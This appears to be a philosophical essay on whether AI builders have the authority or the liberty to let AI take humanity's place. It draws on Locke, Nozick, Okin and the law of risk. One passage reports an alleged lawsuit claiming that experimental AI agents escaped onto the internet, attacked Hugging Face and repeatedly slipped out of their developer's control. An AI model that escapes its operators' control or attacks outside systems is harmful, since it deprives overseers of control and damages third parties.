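Locke's labourers often gain rights over things they did not make. A man who draws water from a fountain owns what is in his pitcher, and a hunter has a claim to a hare while he is still chasing it. In *Creation and Authority*, Franklin-Hall (2012) also rejects the idea that Locke revered the act of making, and thinks readers have missed a distinction between creation and production. In the theological sense Locke inherited, to create something is to bring it out of nothing and give it its nature and proper purposes, which only God does. A producer rearranges things that already exist, and has only the rights over the result that God's law allows.

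Franklin-Hall reads Locke as basing his theory of property on human equality. Everyone needs to use the earth, and people can do so without exploiting one another if each keeps what he has worked for. If this reading is right, Locke's theory cannot give someone authority over other people because he made something, since it begins by assuming that they are his equals.

### Why fathers are not kings

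Locke had a political reason to care about the rights of makers. Sir Robert Filmer had defended absolute monarchy by arguing that fathers naturally have unlimited power over the children they beget, and that kings hold the power Adam first had. Some of Filmer's allies explained this power by saying that a father gives his children life.

In the *Two Treatises*, Locke replies that someone who gives a thing can't always take it back. He also denies that fathers give life in the relevant sense. He challenges any father who thinks he made his child to list the parts of its body, explain how "this engine, which he has framed, thinks and reasons", and mend it when it goes wrong. He adds that most fathers don't intend to have a child, since they are thinking only of "present appetite". And if parents did make their children, the mother would have at least an equal share in the work, so the father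 could claim only "joint dominion".

AI engineers would do better on intention than the fathers Locke describes, since they train large models deliberately. They would do worse on understanding than one might expect of people who build machines, because they can list every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. When the model goes wrong, they may have to retrain it without knowing whether that will fix the problem.

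But relying on the engineers' ignorance would be a mistake. As Franklin-Hall recounts, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if makers had to understand the whole process to own what they made, people wouldn't own the trees they planted and watered. Engineers may also come to understand their systems much better, and Locke admits that someone who really could design a living creature and give it a soul "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship".

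Franklin-Hall asks in a footnote whether people who learned to design a rational being, perhaps an AI, would then have a creator's rights over it. Locke could have answered that people are God's work, so whatever they make is God's too. Franklin-Hall thinks this would make Locke's argument about fathers largely unnecessary. A more natural answer, for anyone who doesn't believe that God owns people, is that nobody can own a rational being, however well they understand it. Nozick (1974) points out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that Locke can't say this, because he thinks God owns everyone.

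Even if making an AI gave its creator rights over it, those rights would not extend to humanity. Filmer based Adam's authority on fatherhood, so it covered only Adam's own descendants. A builder who claims authority over everyone because he made an AI is claiming more than Filmer did, since he didn't make the people he wants to rule.

### If mothers owned their children

Susan Moller Okin turned the example of parents against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Nozick thought that people own themselves and whatever they fairly acquire through labour, gifts and exchange. Okin describes a woman who meets all his conditions for ownership. As *Formalising Moller Okin* (2008) sets out the case, a man freely gives her sperm, and she honestly acquires everything else she needs to bear and raise a child. She never gives the child to anyone else or gives him ownership of himself, and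 she keeps him as a slave.

It is hard to think of a purer case of making something than a mother producing a child. Okin observes, in a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, that a mother uses only "a minute quantity of abundantly available and otherwise useless resources", so nobody else can claim that she used their materials. If making something by one's own labour is enough to own it, she owns her child, and since everyone has a mother, nobody owns themselves. Hicks (2020), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, considers this a devastating conflict, if the argument is sound, between self-ownership and the acquisition of property through labour.

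The conflict also ruins the builder's claim. If mothers own their children, an engineer's mother owns him, together with his labour and any AI he makes with it. (Her own mother has a better claim still, and so on back through the family.)

Libertarians have tried to resolve this contradiction. Andersson, in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, suggests that mothers might own their children at first, but that those "who are allowed to develop self-ownership" come to own themselves. This removes the contradiction but gives little protection to a child whose mother never allows that development. It would also reward an AI company for preventing its systems from developing whatever capacities would free them.

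The better reply is that making something gives ownership of chairs and crops but never of people, which most libertarians could accept. The exception for people comes from a separate principle, that no person belongs to another, which overrides the maker's claim. It can't come from the idea of making, since a mother makes her son more completely than most farmers make their crops. The same principle protects everyone a builder might want to place under an AI's authority, as well as any AI that turns out to be a person.

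### Tomato juice in the sea

Nozick himself doubted that mixing one's labour with something was a good reason for owning it. If an astronaut clears a small patch of Mars, it is unclear whether he owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Nozick also imagines pouring a can of tomato juice that he owns into the sea, where it spreads evenly through the water. It seems absurd to say that he has gained the sea rather than wasted his juice.

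An AI company that released its system might mix its labour with almost everything, because the system could write laws, run hospitals and help people choose whom to marry. The company would not own those laws and marriages, just as Nozick would not own the sea if he spilled his can of tomato juice into it.

A defender could say that labour gives people rights over things because it adds value to them, which pouring tomato juice into the sea does not. Nozick considers this reply and asks why the labourer should get the whole object instead of only the value he added. If AI doubled the world's income, that reasoning would entitle the builders at most to the extra income, and not to decide who governs the people who had become richer.

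A further difficulty is the condition that anyone who takes something must leave enough and as good for others. If Nozick takes a grain of sand from Coney Island, other people can no longer use that grain, but plenty of other grains remain. Humanity has only one future, so someone who takes control of it leaves nothing comparable. Nozick prefers a weaker condition, which allows someone to take a thing even if others lose the chance to acquire things for themselves, as long as the people who could use it before aren't made worse off. A builder might meet that condition if life under AI were good enough to make up for the loss of self-government, but he would have to show this to people who may value self-government more than he does.

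Some scholars doubt that Locke required people to leave enough and as good for others when they acquire property. Layman (2015) finds Jeremy Waldron's argument against that reading compelling, though on this view people in desperate need may still use what others own. But even without the requirement, Locke's theory covers only things that nobody owns yet, such as acorns in a forest. The future that builders would be taking consists largely of the lives of people who already have rights over those lives.

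### Who made AI

If making did confer authority over succession, people would still have to work out who made the AI, and the list might be long. Locke says a loaf of bread is partly the work of the ploughman, the reaper, the thresher and the baker, but also of the people who trained the oxen, mined the iron and felled the timber for the plough. He also includes the work that went into the pitch and tar on the ships that carried the materials.

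The list of people whose work went into a large AI model would include the engineers who trained it, the workers who rated its answers and the investors who paid for its chips. It would also include the researchers at public universities who worked out many of the methods, and the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from. Locke thought that nature supplied only "almost worthless" materials for a loaf of bread, and that almost all its value came from labour. But the materials for an AI model are themselves mostly the product of labour by people other than its developers.

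The company has a good argument for owning what its employees make. Locke says that the turf his servant cuts belongs to him, and an engineer who accepts a salary similarly lets the company keep what she makes. But then the company owns the model because it paid for it. A dentists' pension fund with shares in the company would have a better claim than the engineer who designed the model, even though none of the dentists helped make it. Anyone who thinks that making AI gives people special standing should find this odd.

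The writers are a harder case, because most of them never agreed to anything. Zemer (2006), a copyright scholar, uses Locke's own theory of knowledge to argue that authorship is partly collective. Locke thought people are born without ideas and form them from experience and from talking to others, so no author's ideas are entirely her own work. If that is true of a novelist, it is much more obviously true of a model that learned to write from other people's sentences.

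The company can reply that a novelist doesn't owe royalties to everyone she has read. It can add that learning from a poem leaves the poem where it was, so other people have lost less than they would if somebody drank from their river. These are fair points, and they may show that the company owns its model. (They would not impress a translator who lost her job to a system trained on her translations, though her complaint is about competition as much as about copying.)

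But if the company's authority is supposed to come from making AI, owning it isn't enough. If the writers are also among AI's makers, the company shares dominion with several million other people and would need their agreement. Otherwise, it may own the whole model, but it still has to explain how that gives it authority over anyone else.

### If the AI is a person, and if it isn't

It can't explain this, whatever the AI turns out to be:

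1. An AI that could take humanity's place either is a person, in the moral sense, or is not.
2. If it is a person, nobody can own it, so its makers have no authority that comes from owning it.
3. If it is not a person, they may own it, but owning a thing gives no authority over other people's lives.
4. Deciding succession for everyone requires authority over other people's lives.
5. So owning the AI they made does not give builders authority to decide succession.

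Someone might object to line 2 that people already own persons, because shareholders own companies. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that a company is a legal person, which can make contracts, own property and sue. But the law treats a company as a person only because doing so is useful, and no one feels sorry for a company when its shareholders dissolve it. The persons nobody can own are those who matter morally in their own right, as human beings do.

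The builder might then claim to be like a parent instead of an owner. Parents do have authority over children they don't own, and a young AI that is a person may well need someone to look after it. But Locke thought parents hold this authority for the good of the child, and only until the child can look after itself. He also thought they lose it if they stop caring for the child, and that a foster father who takes over has as much of it as the natural father had. Parents can't appoint their daughter mayor, however gifted she is. Similarly, an AI's makers might have parental authority over the AI, but this would give them no authority over other people and no right to put the AI in charge of them.

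The AI wouldn't acquire authority over humans just by being a person, either. It would have a person's rights, which would be a good reason not to enslave it or switch it off for convenience, but everyone it proposed to govern would have the same rights.

If the AI isn't a person, line 3 applies. Even Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, thought that owning a knife allowed him to leave it where he liked, "but not in your chest". In his view, other people's rights determine which uses of property are permissible, and the owner chooses among those. The owner of an AI may use it to design bridges or write poetry, or leave it switched off. Whether he may use it to govern other people depends on whether anyone may govern them without their agreement, and owning the AI doesn't settle that.

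A defender could propose a status between person and thing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society assigns. A society could assign only some of these, for instance by letting an AI sign contracts and be sued while a company still owned it. This may be a sensible way to deal with many AI systems. But society would assign the rights, so the maker would have only as much authority as other people gave him.

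In practice, nobody may know whether an AI is a person, because the evidence on AI consciousness is so unclear. Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), worries that people would then have to risk one of two serious mistakes, either denying full rights to beings who deserve them or sacrificing real human interests for machines that have none. This is a hard problem for anyone who has to decide how to treat such a system. But if the builder has no authority over humanity whether or not the AI is a person, being unsure which it is doesn't give him any.

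### What makers owe

The law has more often given the makers of dangerous things duties than authority. In the 1860s, a mill owner built a reservoir on his land above a disused mine. According to e-lawresources' *Rylands v Fletcher*, the water drained into the old shafts and flooded a neighbour's working mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owner liable. It approved the rule that a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth said that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been".

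Lawyers call this strict liability, because the neighbour doesn't have to prove carelessness. It suits AI rather well. If a system escapes from a company's computers and wrecks a hospital's records, the hospital shouldn't have to work out what the engineers did wrong. Nor should the company be excused because nobody fully understands these systems, since it chose to keep this one and hoped to profit from it.

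Lord Cairns limited the rule in *Rylands* to a "non-natural use" of land, and later judges read that limit so broadly that the rule declined in the twentieth century "almost to the point of extinction", as Estates Gazette puts it. So it would be unwise to predict from *Rylands* what a court would do about AI. A duty to pay for damage also doesn't forbid the activity that causes it, and the mill owner was allowed to have a reservoir. Whether people may impose a risk on others if they compensate them is a separate question, which Nozick also discussed. Compensation is useless, though, if succession leaves no humans to receive it, or no court that could order an AI to pay.

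Still, the moral idea behind the case is sound, and it counts against the argument from making. The mill owner was responsible for the flood because he owned the reservoir. It would have been very strange for him to claim that building it entitled him to decide whether his neighbour's mine should be under water. A deliberate handover to AI would be worse than the leak, which was an accident.

Makers may also have duties to what they make. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would have no morally relevant differences from human beings and would deserve similar moral consideration, even though people had made them. The makers of such an AI would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and largely for its happiness. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024),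 in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, compare the duties of people who create artificial life to those of a pet owner or a parent.

A company might try to avoid these duties by designing an AI that doesn't mind how it is treated. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza are especially worried about AI that matches human beings but is designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. They want such AIs to be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose. If they are right, an AI's contentment with its planned job wouldn't show that its makers had treated it well. This would be true of an AI designed to enjoy governing humanity, just as it would of one designed to enjoy cleaning floors.

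These duties don't entitle the makers of conscious AIs to give them humanity's future, because parents can leave their children only what belongs to them. Someone who favours succession could argue that good parents want their children to do better than they did and eventually leave them everything, so if conscious AIs are humanity's children, their makers may owe them the future. But if a father promised his son the neighbours' houses, he would have a duty to apologise to his son, and the neighbours could keep their homes. If a company made AIs that could flourish only by ruling humanity, its duties to them would seriously conflict with everyone else's rights, so it shouldn't have made them.

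### Withholding a thing and imposing it

If an AI isn't a person, a company that owns it may still delete it, and may usually refuse to let anyone use it. In *On Mack on Locke on Property*, Peter Vallentyne places control rights at the core of property, including a claim that other people not use the thing without the owner's permission. An engineer who thought her system was dangerous could rely on this claim if a rival or a customer wanted her to release it.

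Nozick extends a maker's rights surprisingly far. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Some patients may die without it. Nozick thinks the researcher has not made them worse off, because they can get the same chemicals, and without him there would be no drug. Many people will find this hard to accept, and might think the researcher has a duty to save lives when he can do so easily. But even they would probably agree that he may withhold a drug he believes is poisonous, and his position would then be closer to that of an AI builder who fears what he has made.

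This claim would let a builder veto one system, but not succession itself. Nozick says that an inventor's patent shouldn't stop people who independently invent the same thing from using it, and suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time others would have needed to invent it. Other companies are working on similar systems, so a builder who deletes his own may only delay succession. The veto would also be much weaker if the AI were a person, because a maker can't destroy a person to keep his options open.

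A veto doesn't include a right to go ahead. A composer may refuse to let anyone perform her symphony, and may even burn the only score, but that doesn't entitle her to play it through loudspeakers in a village square at three in the morning. Burning the score leaves the villagers with everything they would have had if she had never written it, whereas playing it deprives them of sleep, which she has no right to take. Similarly, a company that withholds an AI leaves people as able to govern themselves as they were before, but installing it as their ruler would reduce that ability. If the company waived its own veto over a handover, the other people with standing to refuse would still have theirs.

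A shrewder builder might use the veto to bargain. Like the researcher, he could set his own terms, offering people an AI that will cure their diseases if they accept its rule. He would impose nothing, since each person could refuse. But those who accepted could sign away only their own share in decisions about the future. If he needed everyone under the AI's rule, a single refusal would defeat the plan, and he would again need authority over the person who refused.

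His terms would also become harder to defend once people depended on what he was selling. Nozick thought that the owner of a desert water hole could not charge whatever he liked if all the others dried up, even if that wasn't his fault. In Nozick's view, the property right had never covered using the hole to leave people worse off than they would have been if nobody had been allowed to own it. If an AI company put every other source of medical care out of business and then threatened to switch off its system unless people accepted a handover, it would be in the same position as that owner, except that it would have helped cause the shortage.

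## The claim that no permission is needed to build

A more modest builder claims no authority over anyone, only the freedom to build what he likes until someone gives a good reason to stop him. People treat most inventors this way. A woman who designs a better corkscrew doesn't need permission from the government or from other people who open bottles. If the same is true of AI, builders could bring about succession without anyone having had the authority to decide on it.

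### Innovation allowed by default

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016) defends a general version of this view. He thinks the law should allow new technologies by default, and people should deal with problems as they appear. Anyone who wants to restrict an invention beforehand would have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer calls this an aspiration and accepts that governments sometimes need to step in early.

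Thierer's main example is the internet. In 1982, a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit or politics over the ARPAnet, the government network that grew into the internet, was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer thinks the people who made this rule meant well but couldn't imagine what they were preventing. After the government opened the network to business in the 1990s, online shops, search engines and social networks followed, and their founders didn't need a regulator's approval.

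This history shows that leaving inventors alone can go very well. But the founders of the first online shops had that freedom because public officials chose to give it to them, and the officials could have chosen otherwise.

The moral idea that people may build without permission is older than the internet. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a person to do something, or stop him, only "to prevent harm to others". He didn't count losing a fair competition as this kind of harm, so car makers could put carriage drivers out of work without wronging them. But he thought an act lost the protection of liberty if it posed "a definite risk of damage" to other people. He opposed banning the sale of poisons, because they have innocent uses, but saw nothing wrong with making shopkeepers record who bought them. A follower of Mill could therefore leave most AI research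 alone and still want a record of who was training the most dangerous systems.

### The exceptions

Thierer accepts that some things, such as uranium and bazookas, are too dangerous for trial and error. He lists five features of a harm that can justify precaution. Succession has some of them, depending on the form it takes.

| The harm is | If succession means extinction | If people live comfortably under lasting AI control |
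|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Disputed | Certain, if somebody carries out a handover |
| Tangible | Yes | Partly, since people lose powers but stay healthy |
| Immediate | Disputed | Yes, once the AI is in control |
| Irreversible | Yes | Yes, if it works as intended |
| Catastrophic | Yes | Disputed |

Thierer says that precaution generally doesn't make sense for harms that are improbable or distant. That leaves it unclear what to do about a harm that is improbable but would kill everyone, as some physicists thought the Trinity test might. It makes sense to weigh probability and severity together, so that people need less evidence of danger when the harm would be worse. Immediacy is also a poor guide when prevention takes a long time. If a dam will fail in ten years and repairs take nine, the owner has to start within a year.

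Thierer makes another exception that is more relevant to succession. He finds caution easier to justify for human cloning and genetic experiments, because they concern "the future of what it means to be human". He thinks few other technologies affect that future so directly, and he counts tales of killer robots among the critics' dystopian scenarios. But an AI that could take humanity's place would surely affect what it means to be human at least as much as cloning would, so someone could agree with nearly everything in his book and still want builders of such an AI to get permission.

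### What precaution costs

Thierer's main target is the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that governments should restrict an invention until its developers prove that it won't cause any harm. This version is very demanding, since nobody could prove that a new kind of ladder would never hurt anyone. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* gives a milder version, in which people consider possible future harms and act before they are fully certain. That version might require only that a company test a system before releasing it.

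Thierer's objections are strongest against the demanding version. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that people who must know how something will turn out before they try it can't do anything. Thierer also thinks the harms of precaution are easy to miss. Investors told him, or told reporters he cites, that they avoid medical devices that need official approval, and patients who might have benefited from those devices will never know it. If a ban on advanced AI delayed a cure for dementia by ten years, millions of people would suffer without knowing which law had harmed them.

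Banning something can also be dangerous. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that it makes no sense to avert a catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". A builder could even argue for handover as a precaution, on the grounds that humans with nuclear weapons are too dangerous to leave in charge. So an appeal to caution can't settle the matter until someone compares the risks on both sides.

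Permissionless innovation also harms people, often those who had no part in the experiment. Thierer admires Thomas Edison, who is supposed to have said that his 10,000 failed light bulbs taught him 10,000 ways that wouldn't work. But a failed light bulb costs only the people who chose to pay for the research. An inventor whose failed experiment kills a neighbour's cow learns something at the neighbour's expense. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, whose paper the Emotional AI Lab summarises, complain that some policymakers treat anyone who raises such worries as a Luddite.

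Edison could also try again. Thierer's whole case depends on this, because people learn from mistakes only if they survive them and can do something different next time. He borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's idea that mistakes are "correctable by-products of experimentation". A lasting handover would be an experiment nobody could correct. Someone who values trial and error as much as Thierer does has a strong reason to oppose it, even if he is optimistic about AI.

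### The argument and its first two premises

A builder who wants to rely on this doctrine could argue as follows:

1. Acts that violate nobody's rights need nobody's permission.
2. Building AI that could take humanity's place violates nobody's rights.
3. If the AI does harm people, they can get a remedy afterwards.
4. So builders may proceed without permission.

Lines 1 and 2 would be enough by themselves. Line 3 is there to answer people who say builders violate their rights by putting them in danger. The builder replies that he hasn't wronged anyone yet, and that anyone he does harm can sue him.

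Line 1 overlooks the reason for driving licences. A skilled driver who has never hit anyone still needs one, because other people can't tell which drivers lack skill until someone gets hurt. The builder could say that driving without a licence violates other people's right to some assurance that the driver is safe. That would save line 1 but make line 2 harder to defend, since people might have the same right against the builder.

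Whether line 2 is true depends on how much "building" includes. A student who trains a small language model on her laptop violates nobody's rights. A company violates other people's property rights if it lets its system break into their computers, even during a test. If a company puts an AI in lasting control of a country whose citizens haven't agreed, it violates their right to govern themselves, which any plausible list of rights would include. The difficult cases fall between these, such as when a company trains a system that might do something terrible but probably won't.

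### Remedies after the event

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident of roughly this kind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

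California argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the whole community's rights. OpenAI may have good answers to these allegations.

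A defender of permissionless innovation could cite this case, in which OpenAI built its models without a licence, something went wrong, and a court can now decide what the company should do about it. But a court can help only because Hugging Face still exists, its computers can be repaired, and OpenAI has money and has to obey the court's orders. A court couldn't help after extinction or under an AI that ignored its orders, and money wouldn't restore people's power to govern themselves.

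California wants civil penalties for what OpenAI has done, but it also wants the court to order the company to remove the danger. The complaint quotes current and former employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If those employees turned out to be right, penalties would be useless. On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups had gone further and sued five leading AI companies to halt development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

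Lawsuits also have less effect on a company's behaviour when the possible harm is greater than its wealth. Suppose a company is worth *W*, and its system has a probability *p* of doing damage *D*. If courts work perfectly, the company should expect to pay

*p* × (*D* or *W*, whichever is smaller)

because it can't pay out more than it has. Say the company is worth $1 trillion and there is one chance in 1,000 that its system will kill eight billion people. Valuing each life at only $1 million, the damage would be $8,000 trillion and the expected damage $8 trillion. But the company's own expected loss is one thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If it could remove the danger by spending $2 billion on safety, the threat of a lawsuit would give it no financial reason to do so. In fact the position is worse than this, because nobody would survive to collect even the $1 trillion.

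A government could deal with part of this problem by making builders buy insurance before they start. But no insurer could pay for the end of humanity, and a builder who can't start until an insurer agrees needs the insurer's permission.

### When one person may endanger another

If remedies afterwards aren't enough, builders need some other justification for putting people in danger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to violate someone's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that people would live in fear. If anyone could break your arm as long as he paid you for it, you would worry even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. Nozick also thought it unfair that the person who paid afterwards would keep all the gains from the exchange. If that person had needed your agreement first,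 you might have got a better price.

A builder who promises to pay for any damage still faces two objections. The first is that many people are frightened of AI, and he offers them nothing unless their fears come true. This objection isn't decisive, because people are sometimes frightened of harmless things. The second is that he has skipped the negotiation in which they might have demanded a slower pace or a share of the profits.

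Nozick also saw that banning every risk would be absurd. If any chance of injuring someone violated their rights, nobody could drive a car, fell a tree or cook for guests. He thought society could prohibit some dangerous acts but might owe compensation to the people it stopped. Someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving because he might hurt someone loses an ordinary and important part of life, so the people made safer should help pay for his taxis. They owe nothing to a man who is barred from playing Russian roulette on other people. A ban on building superintelligence would leave the builders able to do nearly everything that other people do, so on Nozick's view they would probably have little claim to compensation.

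This leaves open which risks people may impose. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that everyone has a claim against being put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them can get to work and call an ambulance. AI that helped doctors could be part of such a system if the people it endangered also got the treatment. The risk of extinction is much harder to justify in this way. A farmer in Malawi would be in as much danger as a shareholder in San Francisco, but she would get far less of the profit and isn't endangering anyone in return.

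Someone might require consent instead. This respects people's right not to have strangers risk their lives, and it explains why a surgeon has to ask before she operates. But if everyone's consent were necessary, one person could stop a town from building a fire station by objecting that fire engines sometimes hit people. Consent through elected representatives is more practical, though it would still leave out people in other countries. An AI company's customers can't accept a risk on their neighbours' behalf by agreeing to its terms of service.

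The proposal most favourable to builders is that they may put a person at risk if she can expect to benefit overall. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone an extra ten years of life. Without the AI, a woman of 85 would live another five years and a man of 25 another sixty.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 85 | 5 years | 0.8 × 15 = 12 years |
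| Man of 25 | 60 years | 0.8 × 70 = 56 years |

The woman's life expectancy rises by seven years and the man's falls by four, so a builder who needed everyone to benefit would have to wait for a safer system. If the risk were 10 per cent, the man could expect 63 years, and both would gain. But people may care about more than their own life expectancy, such as whether their grandchildren will live. And a bet with excellent odds can still be wrong if somebody makes it with other people's property, as when a broker secretly invests a client's savings.

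All three proposals might allow a lot of AI research, and none makes it easy to justify a substantial chance of killing everyone. A deliberate handover raises a different problem, because theories of risk deal with harms that might happen, such as a crash on the way to work. If a handover went as the builder planned, people would certainly lose the power to govern themselves. He might still believe they would be better off, but he couldn't defend the loss as an unlikely accident.

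### "Nobody has authority, so anyone may act"

At this point, a builder could ask who is supposed to give him permission. No government rules the whole world, and even a worldwide majority might lack authority to make a permanent choice for the minority and for later generations. He could then argue:

1. Nobody has authority over whether AI takes humanity's place.
2. If nobody has authority over a matter, anyone may act on it as they choose.
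3. So builders may bring about succession.

It may well be true that nobody has authority to decide humanity's succession. But it doesn't follow that anyone may go ahead without permission, because people have duties to one another whether or not anybody is in charge. No country rules the high seas, but a sailor still may not sink a stranger's boat. Philosophical anarchists deny that any state has authority over its citizens, but they don't conclude that murder is permissible. If nobody has authority to decide succession, people keep the rights they already have, including any that a handover would violate.

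The builder could improve this argument by saying that a government which stops him is also deciding humanity's future, since it keeps humans in charge, and that it has no more authority to do that than he has to replace them. This would be a serious objection to a worldwide ban that nobody could repeal. If AI successors would have flourished, such a ban would rule out that future for everyone, including people who wanted it.

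An ordinary law requires much less authority. A government that stops a factory from poisoning a river needs authority to protect the people who live beside the river, but not authority over the future of rivers. It could stop a company from training a dangerous system for the same reason, and a later government could reverse that decision. People might also be entitled to defend themselves against a serious threat without having authority over the person who poses it.

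Even if line 2 were true, it would help the builder less than he hopes, because if anyone may act as they choose, governments may shut down his data centre.

### "Someone worse will build it"

Builders more often say that refusing would be pointless because a more reckless company or a hostile government would build the same thing. This can be a respectable reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who is likely to pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored how much George's convictions mattered to the decision, but it isn't obvious that George would be wrong to accept.

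George's case is simple because there is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the other man out. An AI company usually can't do that. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company can prevent the rival from building by getting there first, it lowers the total risk as long as the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to build otherwise. But if the rival builds anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

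1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent

which is higher than the 10 per cent from the rival alone. The careful company may make things worse still if its success attracts investors to the field or frightens the rival into hurrying. So the argument needs evidence that building will keep the worse system out, or at least that it will help people defend themselves against it.

The argument also depends on an honest judgement of who is worse. If two companies each say they are building only because of the other, they can't both be the safer one, and they may be in a race that neither wanted. A company that means it should be eager for a law that would stop everyone at once, since that would remove its reason for taking the risk.

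If all this favours the builder, he has a reason to build what he needs to stop the worse builder from succeeding. That reason lasts only as long as the threat does, and it can't justify more than the threat requires. It can't justify a handover if the rival was worse because it would have imposed one. George might have been right to take the job, but that wouldn't have made him the right person to decide where to use the weapons.

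Whatever the argument for a liberty to build AI, that liberty doesn't include a power to make the AI other people's government. Similarly, anyone is free to write a constitution for France, and nobody has a right to stop her. But she has no power to put the French under a duty to obey it, even if she finishes it, it is very good, and somebody else was writing a worse one.

### The law in late 2026

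American federal law mostly leaves developers free to build AI. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the order as favouring voluntary cooperation with industry.

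In practice, builders may have less freedom than this claim suggests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. If that is right, some companies do need permission, but the public can't find out the terms.

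Members of Congress have proposed clearer rules. A bipartisan draft in the House would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. For those models, the Senate draft would replace permissionless innovation with rules closer to those for new medicines.

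Some states have tried to protect builders from regulation. Montana was the first to pass a "right to compute" law, in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict people's lawful use of computers, software and AI only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines this as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Preventing human extinction would surely count, though a court might still ask whether a less restrictive rule would have been enough.

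According to its original title, the bill would provide "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure under AI control, such as power stations. The final version requires only that the operator write a risk management policy after installing the system. That may be enough for an ordinary fault, but a shutdown capability would be better for an AI that people might need to switch off quickly.

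Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute and support these laws, argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct, not computing power. For example, they object to a failed California bill that would have regulated AI systems according to their scale, before any of them had hurt anyone. They also stress that the right to compute isn't a right to break the law, so a company whose agents attacked another company's servers couldn't use it as an excuse. Regulating conduct works well for fraud and burglary, where the police can arrest somebody afterwards, but much less well where the first harmful act might leave nobody able to enforce the law.

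The idea has spread slowly. Legislators have introduced bills in Ohio and South Carolina, but New Hampshire's bill did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026), and Gizmodo reports that a measure in Idaho failed in committee. New York has kept special rules for the largest developers. The governor signed amendments in March that limit these rules to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

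In Hohfeld's terms, Montana has given its residents a partial immunity, because the state has made it harder for itself to take away their liberty to use computers. The immunity doesn't bind Congress, and it gives nobody a power over anyone else.

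## Self-interest and unrepresentativeness among those who build AI

Because the law leaves AI builders so free, they make many judgements that affect everyone, such as how dangerous a new system is and whether to train the next one. They know a great deal that helps them judge, but they also stand to gain or lose by the answers, and they are a small and unusual group. Both facts matter when considering whether to take their word about humanity's succession or let them settle it.

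### What a conflict of interest does

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have too much influence on someone's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. A surgeon who owns part of a scanning clinic has a conflict of interest whenever she considers whether a patient needs a scan, even if she orders exactly the scans she would have ordered anyway. The conflict lies in her situation, so someone can point it out without accusing her of anything.

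One effect of a financial interest is to make a person's word less reliable as evidence. If a doctor owns shares in the clinic that would scan her patient, he has less reason to believe her when she says he needs the scan. But this matters only if he has to take her word. If she can show him the lump on an X-ray, her shares have no bearing on whether it is there. In the same way, pointing out that a builder of AI owns shares doesn't answer an argument for succession that anyone can check.

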